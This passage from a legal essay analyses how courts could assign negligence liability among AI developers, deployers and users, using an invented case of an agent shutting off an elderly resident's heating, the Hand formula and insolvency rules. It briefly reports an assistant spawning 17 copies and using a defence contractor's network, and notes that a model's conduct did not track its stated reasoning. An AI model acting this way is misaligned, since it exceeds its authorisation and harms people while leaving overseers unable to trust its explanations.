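Yao accepts that the party most likely to be liable usually also controls the log, and could record too little or keep only the parts that help its case. Yao would therefore treat a missing or selective log as evidence of a defective design. Courts could also assume that the missing entries would have hurt the party that should have kept them, or require that party to prove its case. This helps when a company has kept poor records, but not when the log is complete and still fits several explanations.

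Courts can use Yao's questions without looking inside the model, which is a considerable advantage. But they should rely more on what the agent did than on the subgoals it stated, because Claude Mythos 5's conduct sometimes stayed the same when its written reasoning changed. This is easy in the heating case because anyone can see how turning off a radiator saves money. If the agent had instead emailed the resident's relatives, a court might need the agent's own explanation to decide whether the email was a strange way of saving energy or unrelated to it.

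### Intent as something the law assigns

The fourth proposal starts from how courts already treat intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay discuss *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he was joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American law also enforces contracts that automated systems make with no human watching, and the decision to use such a system supplies the necessary intent.

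Gervais and Nay conclude that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility. A court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute it to the people responsible for the agent, without finding a mental state inside the agent.

They suggest five factors for deciding when to do this. The case is stronger if the agent chose its own methods, if it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, and if its designers encouraged people to rely on it. It is also stronger if nobody can explain the agent's behaviour, or if the agent works in a sensitive field or with vulnerable people. Gervais and Nay tested persistence in 50 trials in which agents met repeated failures. No agent changed its goal, even when it gave up on the task.

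In the heating case, the agent chose its own method, nobody can explain the choice, and an elderly person was at risk. A single command is little evidence of persistence. A court might well treat the command as intentional in the resident's civil claim, and the companies could then no longer argue that nobody had meant to turn off the heating.

Gervais and Nay give three replies to the possible objection that this in effect treats the agent as a legal person. First, a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional in a negligence claim without doing so in a criminal trial, whereas legal personhood would normally apply across the law. Second, responsibility stays with humans and companies. An American appeal court, for instance, treated an algorithm's choice of videos as TikTok's own conduct and did not make the algorithm a defendant. Third, the agent gains no rights to own property or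 bring a claim.

These replies are convincing, but opacity is an odd reason to call an act intentional. If a heating valve closed and no engineer could explain why, nobody would conclude that it meant to close. Gervais and Nay more convincingly suggest that courts might require less proof from claimants, or draw conclusions against a company that deployed a system it cannot explain. Courts can do both without deciding whether the act was intentional.

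Gervais and Nay's proposal suits cases where the cause inside the agent is unknown better than the other proposals do, because it counts the lack of an explanation in the claimant's favour. However, it offers the least help with setting percentages. They say responsibility should follow what each party decides, from the developer's choice of training data to the user's choice of how far to rely on the agent, but they give no formula for comparing these decisions.

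### Which agent was it?

All four proposals assume that investigators can find the agent and the people behind it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

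In that case, a court could not begin Kolt's comparison or draw the arrows in *Operational Agency*. Yao concedes that logs will become harder to interpret when agents delegate work to one another. Arbel and colleagues would require agents to act through A-corps, proposed companies that would hold the agents' money, so that courts could trace every action to a human owner. They also think that human liability alone will not be enough, because agents will increasingly make decisions that nobody reviews. A court could deter the agents themselves by taking some of their A-corp's money and computing power. This assumes that agents will consider such losses when they plan, as a company's managers do. The proposal would also do little for the resident, since the heating case involves one known agent and nobody disputes who supplied it.

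### Comparing a precaution with the harm it avoids

None of the proposals turns its evidence into numbers, but courts have a well-known way of using numbers to decide who was careless. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines, then hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been away without a good excuse. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the chance of the barge breaking away, the seriousness of the injury if it did, and the burden of taking precautions. On this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

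The heating service illustrates how this works, though all the figures here are invented. Suppose the deployer's service runs in 1,000 buildings, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of an incident that causes a $900,000 loss. On average, there would be two incidents a year, or $1.8 million in expected harm. The developer could test the model more thoroughly, the deployer could install a lock that stops the agent from setting a dangerously low temperature, or the users could check the agent's work. The table shows what each precaution would achieve on its own.

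| Precaution, taken alone | Yearly cost | Chance of harm per building | Expected harm left | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.2% | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Developer's testing | $200,000 | 0.1% | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Deployer's lock | $100,000 | 0.02% | $180,000 | $1.62 million |
| Users' checks | $1 million | 0.15% | $1.35 million | $450,000 |

On these figures, the manager was not negligent, because checking would cost $1,000 per building and avoid only $450 of expected harm. The answer could change if he knew his building was unusually dangerous. If checks still removed a quarter of the risk, they would be worth their $1,000 cost once the yearly chance of harm rose above about 0.44%, a little over twice the average. A manager with several frail tenants might be in that position. Reading an alert the service had already sent him would also cost much less than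 checking every command.

The test needs only the chance of harm with and without each precaution, which engineers can estimate from incidents and simulations without explaining the agent's decision. The estimate for the lock should be the most reliable, because the lock works whatever the agent's reasons are. The estimate for the developer's testing is less reliable. Testing reduces risk only if the developer can correct the faults it finds, and investigators may not know whether it would have found this one. Harm is also rare in this example, so engineers might need thousands of simulated winters to tell a 0.2% chance from a 0.1% chance.

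*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way. It also expects developers to argue that the risks of agents are small compared with their benefits, which might even include a cure for cancer. The paper warns against assuming that developers can predict the benefits accurately but not the harms. A simpler answer is that the court is judging the missing precaution, so it should count only the benefits that the precaution would have reduced. If the missing precaution was a temperature lock in an apartment block, the court should not count a cure for cancer, because the lock would not have delayed one.

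### Who should have acted first?

Each company's precaution looks worthwhile by itself, but only the lock is still worthwhile once the other precaution is in place. With the lock installed, $180,000 of expected harm remains. If testing halved that, it would save $90,000 but cost $200,000, so the developer would not be careless for leaving it out. If the testing were done first, the lock would still cut expected harm from $900,000 to $90,000, saving $810,000 at a cost of $100,000.

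The deployer was therefore careless whatever the developer did. Whether the developer was careless depends on what it could expect from the deployer. If the deployer had promised in its contract to install a lock, and the developer had no reason to doubt this, the deployer should bear the whole loss. If the developer released the model without knowing what its customers would do, it had to allow for some of them not installing one. On these figures, testing is worthwhile if the chance that the deployer has no lock exceeds about 14%.

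The shares should also depend on how many deployers use the model. An article on the legal website Lawfare argues that the developer is usually the "least cost avoider", meaning the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Developers control the training and design, and can spread the cost of safety through their prices. In the example, which has only one deployer, the deployer is the cheaper avoider, because its lock costs half as much as the developer's testing and prevents more harm. But the testing could protect every service that runs on the model. With three deployers of this size, it would save $270,000 a year even if all of them had installed locks, which would make it worth its cost.

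If both companies were careless, the court must still decide their shares, which the negligence test does not determine. It could start by setting the shares in proportion to the net benefit of the precaution each company failed to take. The net benefit was $700,000 for the developer's testing and $1.52 million for the deployer's lock, so the developer would bear about 32% and the deployer about 68%. No rule requires this calculation, and a court might reasonably increase the developer's share if the developer had ignored a warning. But a court that started with these figures would at least have to explain why it departed from them.

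*Carroll Towing* divided the loss another way, by separating the collision damage from the sinking damage. The barge's attendant could not have prevented the collision, so his absence did not reduce what the owner could recover for it. But he could have called for help before the barge sank, so the owner could recover only two-thirds of the sinking damage. Similarly, if the manager had ignored an alert for six hours, a court could make him share the cost of the injury caused by the delay, but not of the injury the resident had already suffered. Doctors might be able to estimate how much of the injury the delay caused without knowing anything about the agent.

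### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the court assigns 30% of the responsibility to the developer and 70% to the deployer, and the deployer is insolvent. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes $270,000 of the $900,000 in damages and the resident bears the other $630,000.

Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $900,000 from either defendant. She would collect it from the developer, which could then claim $630,000 from the deployer but would recover nothing. The rule determines who bears the loss when one defendant's share cannot be collected, and it leaves the 70% and 30% shares unchanged.

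Developers can fairly object to paying the whole loss for less than a third of the fault. But the resident was not at fault, and she could not choose the deployer or check whether it was solvent. The developer could have asked for proof of insurance before supplying the model. Joint and several liability would give it a reason to ask, though small deployers might find it harder to get good models. The case for the rule is weaker when the developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer then has no practical way to check who uses it.

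Under joint and several liability, it also matters greatly whether the developer has any share at all. If the developer was entitled to expect a lock, it was not careless and owes nothing in negligence. If the court finds it even 5% responsible, it may have to pay $900,000. The whole sum could therefore depend on the difficult question of who should have acted first.

Some American states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the fault reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 51%, a developer with a 30% share of the fault for $900,000 in damages would owe $270,000. A developer with a 50% share would owe $450,000, and one with a 51% share would owe the full $900,000. A jury that knew this could double or halve the developer's liability by moving one percentage point of fault.

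*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses invented cases to test whether mock jurors adjust the shares of fault to trigger or avoid such rules. It cites a study by Best and Donohue of a similar threshold, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% in places where victims who were mostly to blame recover nothing. This is consistent with jurors adjusting their percentages to protect victims, although the places may have differed in other ways. The paper also cites research by Hans, which found no support for the simple idea that jurors find against companies because companies have money.

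Another approach is to divide an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. Suppose the court had found the developer 30% responsible, the deployer 60% and the manager 10%. The developer and the manager would then split the deployer's $540,000 three to one, so the developer would owe $675,000 in total and the manager $225,000. That seems harsh on a manager whose only mistake was to overlook a setting, and a legislature could protect people in his position by exempting very small shares.

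Compulsory insurance would avoid much of this difficulty. Yao accepts that holding a party liable does not compensate the victim if that party cannot pay. Gervais and Nay also suggest compulsory insurance or shared compensation funds. If the deployer's insurer paid the $630,000, the resident would recover her whole loss and the developer would bear only $270,000 under either rule.
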